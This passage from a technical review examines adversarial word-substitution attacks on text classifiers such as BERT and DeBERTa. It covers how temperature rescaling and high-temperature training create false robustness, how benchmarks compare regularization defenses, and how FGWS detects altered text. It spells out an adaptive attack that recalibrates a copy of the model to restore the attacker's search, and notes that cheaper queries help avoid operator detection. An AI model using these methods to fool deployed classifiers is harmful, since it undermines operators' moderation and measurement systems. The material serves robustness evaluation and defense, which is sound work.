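| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| PGD-K, normalized gradients | 99.96% | 88.6% | 39.9% | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| ASCC, normalized gradients | 99.97% | 87.8% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 64.0% | 67.4% |

Dividing the model's logits by a low temperature raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 36.5 points. The whole gain came from the attack getting worse at finding adversarial texts. Rescaling doesn't change the label the model gives any text, so every adversarial text that fooled the original model still fools the rescaled one, and the model is no more robust.

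The effect was even larger on AG News, where rescaling alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. PGD-K, the best real defense against PWWS in the same tests, reached 45.9% under TextFooler. Rescaling also raised accuracy for other models on Rotten Tomatoes, from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT. The gain was smaller on Twitter Emotion, where DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 16.6%.

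The last four rows of the table come from training methods that, unlike rescaling, a researcher might use as a defense in good faith. Raina and colleagues first noticed the problem in DDi-AT, their text version of an image method that Latorre and colleagues proposed in 2023. Adversarial training usually updates the model against one harmful shift per text, which can leave the model more vulnerable to other shifts. DDi-AT finds several harmful shifts, combines their gradients into a single direction meant to help against all of them, and normalizes the result.

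Gradient normalization replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

so that it has the same length at every update. Gradient clipping, which is more common, shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a limit. When Raina and colleagues tried the options separately, normalization turned out to be the cause of the overconfidence. With no other defense, average confidence was 99.96% with normalization, 97.0% with clipping and 97.1% with neither. DDi-AT's confidence likewise fell from 99.97% to about 97% without normalization.

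They don't explain why normalization has this effect, but a likely reason is that it keeps well-classified texts influential. In ordinary training, the gradient for the correct class's logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that class. The size is 0.4 at 60% confidence but only 0.01 at 99%, so the model learns almost nothing more from texts it already classifies well. Normalization enlarges the small gradients from batches of such texts, so training keeps pushing their logits apart.

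A false gain can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong settings. With more search steps, DDi-AT's corrected accuracy under PWWS (given earlier) rose, but its score under the ordinary attack fell.

| Search steps | PWWS, ordinary attack | PWWS, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |

A researcher who tuned DDi-AT with the ordinary attack would pick three steps, the least robust of these settings.

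### Attacking a recalibrated copy

An attacker who knows about the problem can undo it in three steps.

1. Collect the model's logits for a set of unaltered, labeled texts, and fit the temperature $T_a$ that makes the correct labels $y_n$ most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{n} -\log p(y_n \mid X_n;\, T)$$

2. Divide the model's logits by $T_a$, and run the usual attack on the rescaled copy.
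3. Submit the finished texts to the original model.

The copy and the original always predict the same label, so every text that fools the copy also fools the original. Attacking the copy is an adaptive attack that needs no new search method.

Raina and colleagues also tried a slower way to choose the temperature. They attacked the validation texts with DeepWordBug at one temperature after another to find the one where the model did worst. Accuracy under attack is high at very low temperatures, falls in the middle and tends to rise again at very high ones, so a simple search that keeps narrowing the range can find the minimum. They then used the temperature they found for all four attacks.

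The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. They didn't run the slower search on every model.

| Model | Ordinary attack | Temperature fitted on clean texts | Temperature found by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Rescaled, very low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Rescaled, very high temperature | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| Normalized gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | – |
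| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| PGD-K, normalized gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% | – |
| ASCC, normalized gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% | – |
| PGD-K | 19.9% | 19.9% | – |
| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% | – |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% | – |

PGD-K with normalized gradients looked more than three times as robust as the ordinary model, but fitting a temperature removed the entire gain. Without normalization, PGD-K, FreeLB and ASCC lost no robustness under the same test, so the small gains noted earlier are real, and the test doesn't simply strengthen every attack.

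The row for ASCC with normalized gradients may be unreliable. Its calibrated scores match those of ASCC without normalization to the last published digit under all four attacks, and so does the variation between training runs. Separately trained models are unlikely to agree this closely, so one row probably repeats the other's results. PGD-K's two rows differ, and they support the same conclusion.

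Fitting a temperature on clean texts failed for the underconfident model, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterward. Raina and colleagues point out that an underconfident model needs a temperature between 0 and 1, a much narrower range than the values above 1 that suit an overconfident model. The problem seems to be the fitting procedure, because the slower search did find a temperature that brought the score back to 17.8%.

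The slower search repeats a whole attack many times, and the operator of an online classifier might notice so many similar queries and block the sender. Fitting a temperature requires only queries with unaltered texts, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for any test of robustness.

They tried two alternatives to adjusting the temperature, but neither was an adequate substitute. In the first, they attacked the ordinary model and tested DDi-AT on the resulting texts. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 52.5%, close to the 56.5% under a direct attack and far above the 18.4% after calibration. Si and colleagues had found that texts made to fool one model often fail to fool another, so this test would have missed most of DDi-AT's weakness.

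The second alternative, Platt scaling, corrects the probabilities by fitting more than one number. For the overconfident rescaled model, it left accuracy under TextFooler at 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points between runs. For the underconfident one, accuracy rose to 70.3%, so the correction made the model look even more robust than it is.

The attack depends on seeing precise scores. An attacker who receives exact probabilities can take their logarithms, which differ from the logits only by a constant, and rescale those. If the service rounds its scores to 1 and 0, changing the temperature cannot recover the lost information. In that case, overconfidence has some practical value, but no more than returning only the label would.

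### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues next tried to turn the effect into real robustness. They divided the logits by a large temperature, such as 200, during training, then used the model at a temperature of 1.

For two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the other one. The training loss is then

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m/T}\right)$$

At a temperature of 1, a gap of 2 between the logits gives 88% confidence. At 200, the same confidence takes a gap of 400, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. When they trained at a temperature of 100, the gaps on Rotten Tomatoes were much wider. Their proposed explanation is that an attack then has to move the logits farther to change the label.

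Wide gaps between logits can't fully explain why these models look robust. Multiplying all the output layer's weights by 200 would widen every gap 200-fold but give no protection, because each word swap would also move the logits 200 times as far. Robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to how far a swap moves the logits, and calibration removes any factor common to both.

The shape of the loss suggests another possible explanation. When $T$ is much larger than $m$, the loss is almost a straight line:

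$$L \approx \ln 2 - \frac{m}{2T}$$

At a high temperature, widening a gap lowers the loss by about the same amount whether the gap is small or large. At a temperature of 1, moving a text farther from the boundary barely lowers the loss once the model classifies that text with high confidence. High-temperature training may therefore give the easy texts a larger safety margin. This is a conjecture, and Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

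A model trained this way is extremely overconfident at a temperature of 1, so its scores need the same correction. The next table gives DeBERTa's results on Rotten Tomatoes, with normalized gradients in every column.

| Attack | Trained at 1, calibrated | Trained at 200, not calibrated | Trained at 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
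| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

Without calibration, high-temperature training appears to gain 37.8 points under TextFooler. After calibration, the gain is only 8.0 points, about a fifth as large, and clean accuracy falls by one point. The calibrated score also varied by 4.6 points between training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the benefit appears under all four attacks, and RoBERTa and BERT each gained about 6 points under TextFooler when trained at a temperature of 100, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

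The uncalibrated score of 56.6% is close to the 54.4% of the ordinary model with rescaled outputs, but after calibration the two models are nine points apart. The results of an ordinary attack therefore can't show whether a model has become somewhat more robust or hasn't changed at all.

Raina and colleagues kept gradient normalization in these experiments because it protects clean accuracy. Without it, training at a temperature of 200 gave the same calibrated accuracy under TextFooler, but clean accuracy fell to 85.1%. They also doubled the length of ordinary training to check whether more learning would have the same effect, but accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.8%.

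They describe high temperature as complementary to adversarial training, because every method they tried did better under TextFooler with it than without it. But the combinations did little or no better under that attack than high temperature alone. At a temperature of 200, PGD-K scored 24.6%, FreeLB 25.2%, data augmentation with DeepWordBug texts 26.9% and ASCC 27.4%, compared with 26.8% for high-temperature training alone. Once the temperature is high, the more computationally intensive searches for harmful shifts seem to add little.

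Results on other datasets were mixed. The table shows calibrated accuracy under TextFooler at the most favorable temperature tested, except for AG News, where both rows use a temperature of 20. In QNLI, the model decides whether a passage answers a question. CoLA is the grammar test mentioned earlier, and MRPC is the paraphrase test.

| Dataset | Training texts | Trained at 1 | Trained at a high temperature | Change in clean accuracy |
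|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,670 | 38.8% | 43.9% (at 10) | +0.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 8,530 | 18.8% | 26.8% (at 200) | −1.0 |
| CoLA | 8,550 | 5.4% | 9.2% (at 10) | +0.5 |
| AG News, reduced | 10,000 | 32.3% | 38.3% (at 20) | −0.7 |
| Twitter Emotion | 16,000 | 6.5% | 11.8% (at 200) | −7.1 |
| AG News, full | 96,000 | 29.5% | 23.5% (at 20) | about 0 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 20.7% | 23.5% (at 50) | −0.2 |

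On AG News, the same temperature added 6 points with 10,000 training texts but removed 6 with 96,000. Raina and colleagues had no explanation for the loss and suggested studying the dataset further. The QNLI gain is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so the method has no clear benefit on either of the two large training sets. It may help mainly when training data is limited. Twitter Emotion fits this pattern poorly, because the dataset is small but robustness didn't improve much until clean accuracy had fallen by seven points.

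A defender also has to tune the temperature for each dataset. On MRPC, training at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler by 5 points, but training at 50 lowered it by 7. The best temperature was usually similar for all four attacks, so a defender could choose it by testing against only one, as long as the test included calibration.

### Defensive distillation, and what later tests leave out

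Defensive distillation, an older defense that Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, also relied on training at a high temperature, such as 20. It trains one network and records its class probabilities at that temperature. A second network of the same size learns to reproduce these softened probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs at a temperature of 1.

Soll, Hinz and colleagues tested defensive distillation on a small convolutional network, using news items and Amazon film reviews, in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their attack ranked words by the gradient of the loss and could delete, insert or replace words. Candidates included WordNet synonyms, common typing errors and words that occurred in only one class of the training texts. In one example, inserting "Yukos", the name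 of an oil company, into a basketball report changed its label from sports to world news.

| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success rate | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |

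The ranges cover distillation temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Distillation made the attacker change slightly more words but rarely stopped an attack, and it lowered clean accuracy on the film reviews by at least six points. It also gave little protection against adversarial texts generated by attacking another network.

Soll and colleagues suggest that defensive distillation hides the exact gradient, which stops image attacks that add the gradient to the input. Their text attack used the gradient only to rank words, and a distorted gradient may still be good enough for that. They note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation for images by restoring the hidden gradient. Calibration later did something similar for text by restoring the hidden scores.

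Raina and colleagues' overconfident models did disrupt the word ranking, so gradients or scores can become too weak even to rank words. The distilled network may have differed because it learned mostly from softened probabilities, which it can match with moderate gaps between the logits. In training on ordinary labels at a high temperature, the loss always falls as the gap widens, so the outputs come closer to 0 and 1.

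High-temperature training still needs this check on other kinds of data. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high-temperature training makes image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks. Hidden gradients could produce the same results, so these attacks alone can't establish that the classifiers are more robust.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* tests high-temperature training as a defense and credits it with countering the illusion of robustness. But its attacks used the TextAttack library's default settings, which don't recalibrate the model first. For DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 10 on Rotten Tomatoes, it reports 47.8% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, about twice the 23.2% that Raina and colleagues measured at that temperature after calibration. The models and training differ somewhat, but skipping calibration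 would produce a gap in this direction and of roughly this size.

The test could also clarify results for newer defenses. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, introduced PURE, which finds the direction in which a text's word vectors vary most and removes it from all of them. PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.3% to 30.4%, again with the library's default settings. Removing that direction could make the model less sensitive to word swaps, but it could also change the size of the logits. Fitting a temperature would help tell these effects apart. PURE also computes the direction with a randomized algorithm. If the result varies between queries, some of the gain could come from noise in the attacker's search. Repeating each query and averaging the answers would test for that.

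## The 2025 benchmark and regularization defenses

High-temperature training is one of a few defenses, known as regularization methods, that change only the loss the model learns from. It doesn't search for harmful word swaps or embedding shifts. Regularization methods need no synonym list and add little to training time. In January 2025, Yang Wang and Chenghua Lin published *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark that compares four existing regularization methods and a new one of their own with three methods that shift embeddings. High-temperature training did far better than the rest, but most of its lead probably comes from the model's overconfidence rather than real robustness.

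### The rules

The 2021 benchmark used news items and full-length film reviews. Wang and Lin chose six datasets with shorter texts and more varied tasks, and released their code as AdvBench4Text.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film-review sentences | 2 | 6,920 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | sentiment of film-review sentences | 2 | 8,530 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 3,668 |
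| SciTail | whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 23,088 |
| SIQA | questions about social situations | 3 | 33,410 |
| CSQA | questions about everyday knowledge | 5 | 9,741 |

They trained BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the larger BGE-M3, but tested only RoBERTa on the last two datasets. The next table compares their rules with those of Li and colleagues.

| | 2021 benchmark | 2025 benchmark |
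|---|---|---|
| Attacks | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack | TextFooler, TextBugger |
| Words changed | at most 30% (AG News) or 10% (IMDB) | no limit stated |
| Queries | at most 50 per word of text | no limit stated |
| Similarity to the original | one threshold for every attack | each attack's library default |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | the full test set, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 |
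| Defenses with synonym lists | included, with a separate list | excluded |

The 2025 benchmark lets the attacker rewrite a larger part of each text than the 2021 benchmark does, and the two have no dataset in common, so comparing their scores means little. The 2025 comparison also omits FreeLB++ and RanMASK, although neither needs a synonym list, so its top-scoring defense was not tested against the top-scoring one from 2021.

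If an attacker alters one sentence of a matching pair in MRPC, the two may no longer mean the same thing, and a classifier that changes its label could be right. TextFooler's loose synonyms make this fairly likely. Low MRPC scores may therefore exaggerate how often the models were wrong, and a defense can score higher by missing a real difference. Topic and sentiment datasets mostly avoid this problem.

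Wang and Lin left out generative language models because the ones they tried were less accurate on unaltered text than fine-tuned encoders. Llama3-8B, given no examples, classified 76.9% of MRPC pairs correctly, compared with 84.4% for BERT. But Wang and Lin also list a published score of 98% on SST-2 for ChatGPT-3.5 given five examples, which is higher than any of their encoders scored. Low accuracy therefore isn't a good reason to exclude generative models in general.

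### How the regularization defenses work

Ordinary training keeps rewarding a model for becoming more confident about texts it already classifies correctly. Flooding-X and label smoothing both limit this reward.

Flooding-X, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the training loss from settling below a floor $b$, called the flood level. The flooding formula replaces the loss $L$ with

$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b$$

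The formula leaves the loss unchanged when it is above the floor. When the loss falls below the floor, the formula reverses the direction of the update, so training raises the loss again. With a floor of 0.1, for example, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. The original loss then hovers around 0.1, which corresponds to about 90% confidence in the correct label.

Label smoothing changes the labels instead. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100% for the correct class $y$. With $K$ classes and a smoothing coefficient $\varepsilon$, the target for class $k$ becomes

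$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and a coefficient of 0.2, the targets are 90% and 10%. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is 2.2 above the other one, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

Adversarial label smoothing uses the model's current predictions to decide where the smoothing weight goes. One form gives all of it to the class with the lowest predicted probability. With two classes, that is normally the wrong class, so this form is nearly the same as standard smoothing with twice the coefficient. Four of the six datasets have two classes, which may be why neither standard nor adversarial smoothing was consistently better.

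Wang and Lin call high-temperature training TTSO (training-time temperature scaling optimization). They divided the logits by 10 throughout training, which pushes them apart, whereas label smoothing keeps them close together.

Their own variant, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = T_{base} + \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is high when the model is uncertain. With the published settings, $T_{base} = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this adjustment is tiny. Entropy can't exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$ with two classes, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. With the five possible answers in CSQA, it can't exceed 10.8. Wang and Lin say in one passage that uncertain predictions get a lower temperature and in another that they get a higher one, which matches the formula.

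### The scores

The first table of results is for BERT on SST-2.

| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| PGD-K | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% |
| TA-VAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% |
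| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

The next table shows each defense's average gain or loss under TextFooler across all four models, in percentage points. It includes TA-VAT because that method had the largest average gain of the three that shift embeddings.

| Defense | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with no defense* | *7.4%* | *6.4%* | *4.0%* | *44.8%* |
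| TA-VAT | +2.0 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +5.1 |
| Flooding-X | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Label smoothing | +7.3 | +9.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | +9.6 | +8.0 | +3.7 | +3.6 |
| TTSO | +39.7 | +35.2 | +41.6 | +8.4 |
| TTSO++ | +41.6 | +36.8 | +43.1 | +10.1 |

None of the regularization methods changed clean accuracy by more than 1.7 points for any model. On the published figures, TTSO is an unusually strong defense, with more than three times the gain of label smoothing on the two sentiment datasets and more than ten times on MRPC.

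The lead nearly disappears on the two question-answering datasets. TTSO raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 58.0% to 59.2% on SIQA and from 48.2% to 49.1% on CSQA. TTSO++ reached 63.0% on SIQA and 50.9% on CSQA, while TA-VAT reached 62.3% on SIQA. The attack was unusually weak on both datasets. It made only 12 to 16 queries per question and fooled the undefended model on fewer than a fifth of the questions the model had answered correctly.

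Outside question answering, TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, by an average of 1.7 points under TextFooler. The gain is too consistent to be luck, but a temperature change of at most 3.5% is unlikely to have caused it. The code may differ from the formula, or one method may have been tuned more than the other.

### Why the lead of high-temperature training is doubtful

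High-temperature training leaves a model extremely overconfident, so Raina and colleagues recalibrated their models before attacking them. Wang and Lin describe no such step.

Both teams trained models at a temperature of 10 on two of the same datasets, so their gains can be compared. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, with the training temperature above each column.

| Data and model | 2025 benchmark, at 1 | 2025 benchmark, at 10 | Gain | Recalibrated, at 1 | Recalibrated, at 10 | Gain |
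|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 31.3 | 21.0% | 25.9% | 4.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 35.6 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 5.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 37.9 | 18.8% | 23.2% | 4.4 |
| MRPC, DeBERTa | 3.0% | 50.8% | 47.8 | 38.8% | 43.9% | 5.1 |

The gain is about 5 points in every row with recalibration and six to nine times as large without it. Even at a training temperature of 200, the best that Raina and colleagues found for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the gain after recalibration was only 8 points.

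Wang and Lin also used a later version of DeBERTa than Raina and colleagues, and trained for four passes through the data instead of five. Raina and colleagues normalized the gradients, but that is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, because leaving out normalization hardly changed their recalibrated scores. A more puzzling difference is that undefended BERT kept 3.9% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes in one paper and 21.0% in the other, although both teams ran TextFooler with the same library's default settings. Something in the procedure must have differed, so it is better to compare the gains than the scores themselves, and even the gains are only roughly comparable.

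The large gains could still be real if Wang and Lin also divided the logits by 10 when they ran the finished models, because the confidence scores would then be close to normal and the attack would work properly. They don't state which temperature they used at that stage. A temperature of 1 would be expected to produce a false gain of about this size. In single precision, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between two logits exceeds about 17. A model trained at a temperature of 10 reaches that gap at a training confidence of only about 85%, so most of its correct predictions would look completely certain to an attacker. Raina and colleagues found that rescaling alone, which can't make a model more robust, raised accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes to between 46% and 54% for the same three kinds of model. TTSO's scores are all lower than the corresponding scores from rescaling.

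The query counts are consistent with this. Under TextBugger on SST-2, RoBERTa with adversarial label smoothing kept 52.5% accuracy, and the attack needed 49 queries per text. With TTSO, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 56.8%, but the attack needed 102 queries. For BERT on MRPC, TTSO raised the number of queries from 73 to 221. A stalled search could produce this pattern. An attacker who sees scores fall keeps the swaps, and the text soon differs so much from the original that the similarity filter rejects most further candidates before they reach the model. If no swap appears to help, the text stays unchanged, the filter rejects fewer candidates, and the attacker sends far more of them to the model.

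The first-place ranking of TTSO and TTSO++ therefore shouldn't count as evidence that they are the best defenses. If the real gain on Rotten Tomatoes is about 5 points, high-temperature training is well behind label smoothing, which gained 7.5 to 14.1 points there, depending on the model. Recalibrating the benchmark's own models would settle the question and requires fitting only one number per model.

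### Label smoothing and Flooding-X

Label smoothing's gains are more believable. Wang and Lin didn't recalibrate these models either, but they used smoothing coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5. With two classes, the standard method then trains the model to give the correct class a probability between 75% and 95%, and an attacker can see the effect of every swap in scores in that range. Both versions of smoothing also raised accuracy under TextFooler in all 16 combinations of model and dataset outside question answering, which none of the methods that shift embeddings did. Wang and Lin cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues that also found smoothing helpful, against attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

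Smoothing's advantage over embedding shifts is less certain. On SciTail, TA-VAT gained more than either version of smoothing, and on MRPC it did about as well. Wang and Lin tried five smoothing coefficients but ran PGD-K, FreeLB and TA-VAT with default settings of five steps. Five steps was far from the best setting for FreeLB++ in the 2021 benchmark. Better settings might narrow the gap on sentiment, though no one has tried 30 steps on these datasets.

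Flooding-X made models less robust to TextFooler in 7 of the 16 combinations. It improved BERT's results by 1.5 to 5.2 points, but changed those of the other three models little except on SciTail. Wang and Lin suggest that keeping the loss high prevents a model from learning detailed boundaries between classes, and they report that Zhu and Rao also found flooding ineffective in 2023.

Later tests support both conclusions. They come from the paper on PURE, the defense that removes the direction in which a text's word vectors vary most. The tests aren't fully independent, since Yang Wang and Chenghua Lin co-wrote that paper too. Wang and colleagues again used full test sets and default attacks, and added the PWWS attack. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. The three datasets not yet described are CR (opinions in customer reviews), SUBJ (whether a sentence is subjective) and SICK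 (how the meanings of two sentences relate).

| Dataset | No defense | Flooding-X | Adversarial label smoothing | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5.4% | 3.5% | 15.4% | 25.9% |
| CR | 4.0% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 37.2% |
| SUBJ | 25.3% | 24.2% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| MRPC | 2.3% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 17.2% |
| SICK | 20.8% | 24.8% | 29.2% | 38.7% |

Adversarial label smoothing helped on all six datasets, while Flooding-X hurt on four. On SST-2, Flooding-X had raised BERT's score by 5 points in the benchmark but lowered it by 2 in this test. Gains of a few points for a single model are evidently unreliable, even between tests run by some of the same people.

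### PURE under nearly the same tests

PURE had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on five of the six datasets. The exception was MRPC, where DNE scored 22.0%, but its clean accuracy there was only 73.0%, compared with 82.2% for PURE. PURE's loss of clean accuracy ranged from zero on Rotten Tomatoes to 3.5 points on CR.

Wang and colleagues didn't include TTSO or TTSO++ in the comparison. TTSO's published scores for BERT under TextFooler are higher than PURE's on all three datasets where both papers tested BERT, which are SST-2 (41.6% to 30.4%), Rotten Tomatoes and MRPC. If TTSO's gains are mostly false, PURE may be more robust, but nobody has recalibrated PURE either.

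PURE has two parts, and neither helps much alone. It first removes the main direction, then uses a step with no learned weights to mix information between the word vectors before the model averages them. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with only the direction removed, 16.1% with only the mixing step, and 30.4% with both. PURE was much weaker on Qwen2.5, a generative model, where removing one direction raised accuracy under attack only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

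Some of PURE's gain may come from its randomized calculation of the main direction. When Wang and colleagues used an exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 fell from 30.4% to 24.5%, so about three quarters of the gain remained. On MRPC it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the undefended model's 2.3%, but clean accuracy also dropped by more than 6 points, which suggests that the exact version trained badly on that dataset. Wang and colleagues speculate that the randomized version makes effective attacks harder to find because its output is unpredictable.

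They also compared PURE with data augmentation on SST-2, adding up to four adversarial versions of each training sentence. More versions helped at first, but the benefit leveled off at three or four, and none of the augmented models was as robust as PURE.

### Training time

Regularization methods have a clear advantage in training time. The table gives training time as a multiple of ordinary fine-tuning. The first three columns of figures come from Wang and Lin, who used RoBERTa, and the last from Wang and colleagues, who used BERT.

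| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA | MRPC, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| TA-VAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| InfoBERT | – | – | – | 3.8 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| TTSO | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | – |
| TTSO++ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
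| AdvFooler | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| PURE | – | – | – | 1.2 |

The methods that shift embeddings take longer because each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. How much longer is known only roughly. With five steps on MRPC, PGD-K took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training in one paper's test and 3.3 times as long in the other's. Neither paper timed FreeLB++, which used 30 steps on AG News. At FreeLB's measured time per step, those 30 steps would take about 13 to 19 times as long as ordinary training, while counting passes alone gives an estimate of about 30 times.

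For a model in heavy use, the time to classify each text can matter more than training time. PGD-K, FreeLB and the regularization methods don't change classification time, because the finished model runs normally. Wang and colleagues measured 1.1 times the normal time for PURE and 1.5 times for AdvFooler. They list SAFER at 1.0 and DNE at 3.0, but the table seems to swap the two, because the robustness gain it gives for each matches the other's in the main results. Even 3.0 would be surprisingly low for SAFER, which took more than 20 times as long as ordinary BERT in Hoang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues probably averaged over far fewer random copies of each text, which may also help explain why SAFER reached only 7.6% under TextFooler on SST-2.

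## Detecting and repairing altered text

The operator of a classifier can also check whether someone has altered a text before trusting its label. Detection flags a suspect text so the operator can discard it or pass it to a person. Repair undoes the attack's effect so the classifier gives the label it would have given the original. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that discarding an altered text is sometimes better than repairing it. A company that measures opinion from customer reviews wants the views of real customers, so an attacker's review would distort its results even if it were labeled correctly.

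### Detection scores and false alarms

A detector gives each text a suspicion score and flags texts that score above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of altered texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers often fix the false positive rate at 10% and compare true positive rates.

They also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random altered text gets a higher suspicion score than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

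Neither measure gives the share of alarms that are real, called precision, because that depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all texts is altered, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, precision is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

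| Share of texts altered | Real attacks flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

At a 10% false positive rate, if 1% of texts are altered, a moderator has to read 12 flagged texts to find one real attack. Raising precision to 90% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Scores measured at the 10% rate don't show how many attacks a detector would catch at 0.1%.

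Some papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Like precision, it falls as altered texts become rarer, so a detector gets a higher F1 score on a test in which half the texts are altered than it would where attacks are rare.

### FGWS: swapping rare words for common ones

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDB, the words that the PWWS attack replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, while their substitutes occurred about 150 times, not counting those that never occurred. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) reverses these swaps and measures the effect on the classifier's prediction.

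1. Find every word in the text that occurs in the training data less often than a set threshold.
2. Look up its synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbors in GloVe, and choose the most frequent of them. If that word is more common than the original, put it in the original's place.
3. Classify the text before and after these swaps.
4. Flag the text if confidence in the first predicted label falls by more than a second threshold, $\gamma$.

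Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. In one of their examples, RoBERTa was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then labeled the text negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, which repaired the text. Confidence in the negative label fell to about 0.1%, and this drop revealed the attack.

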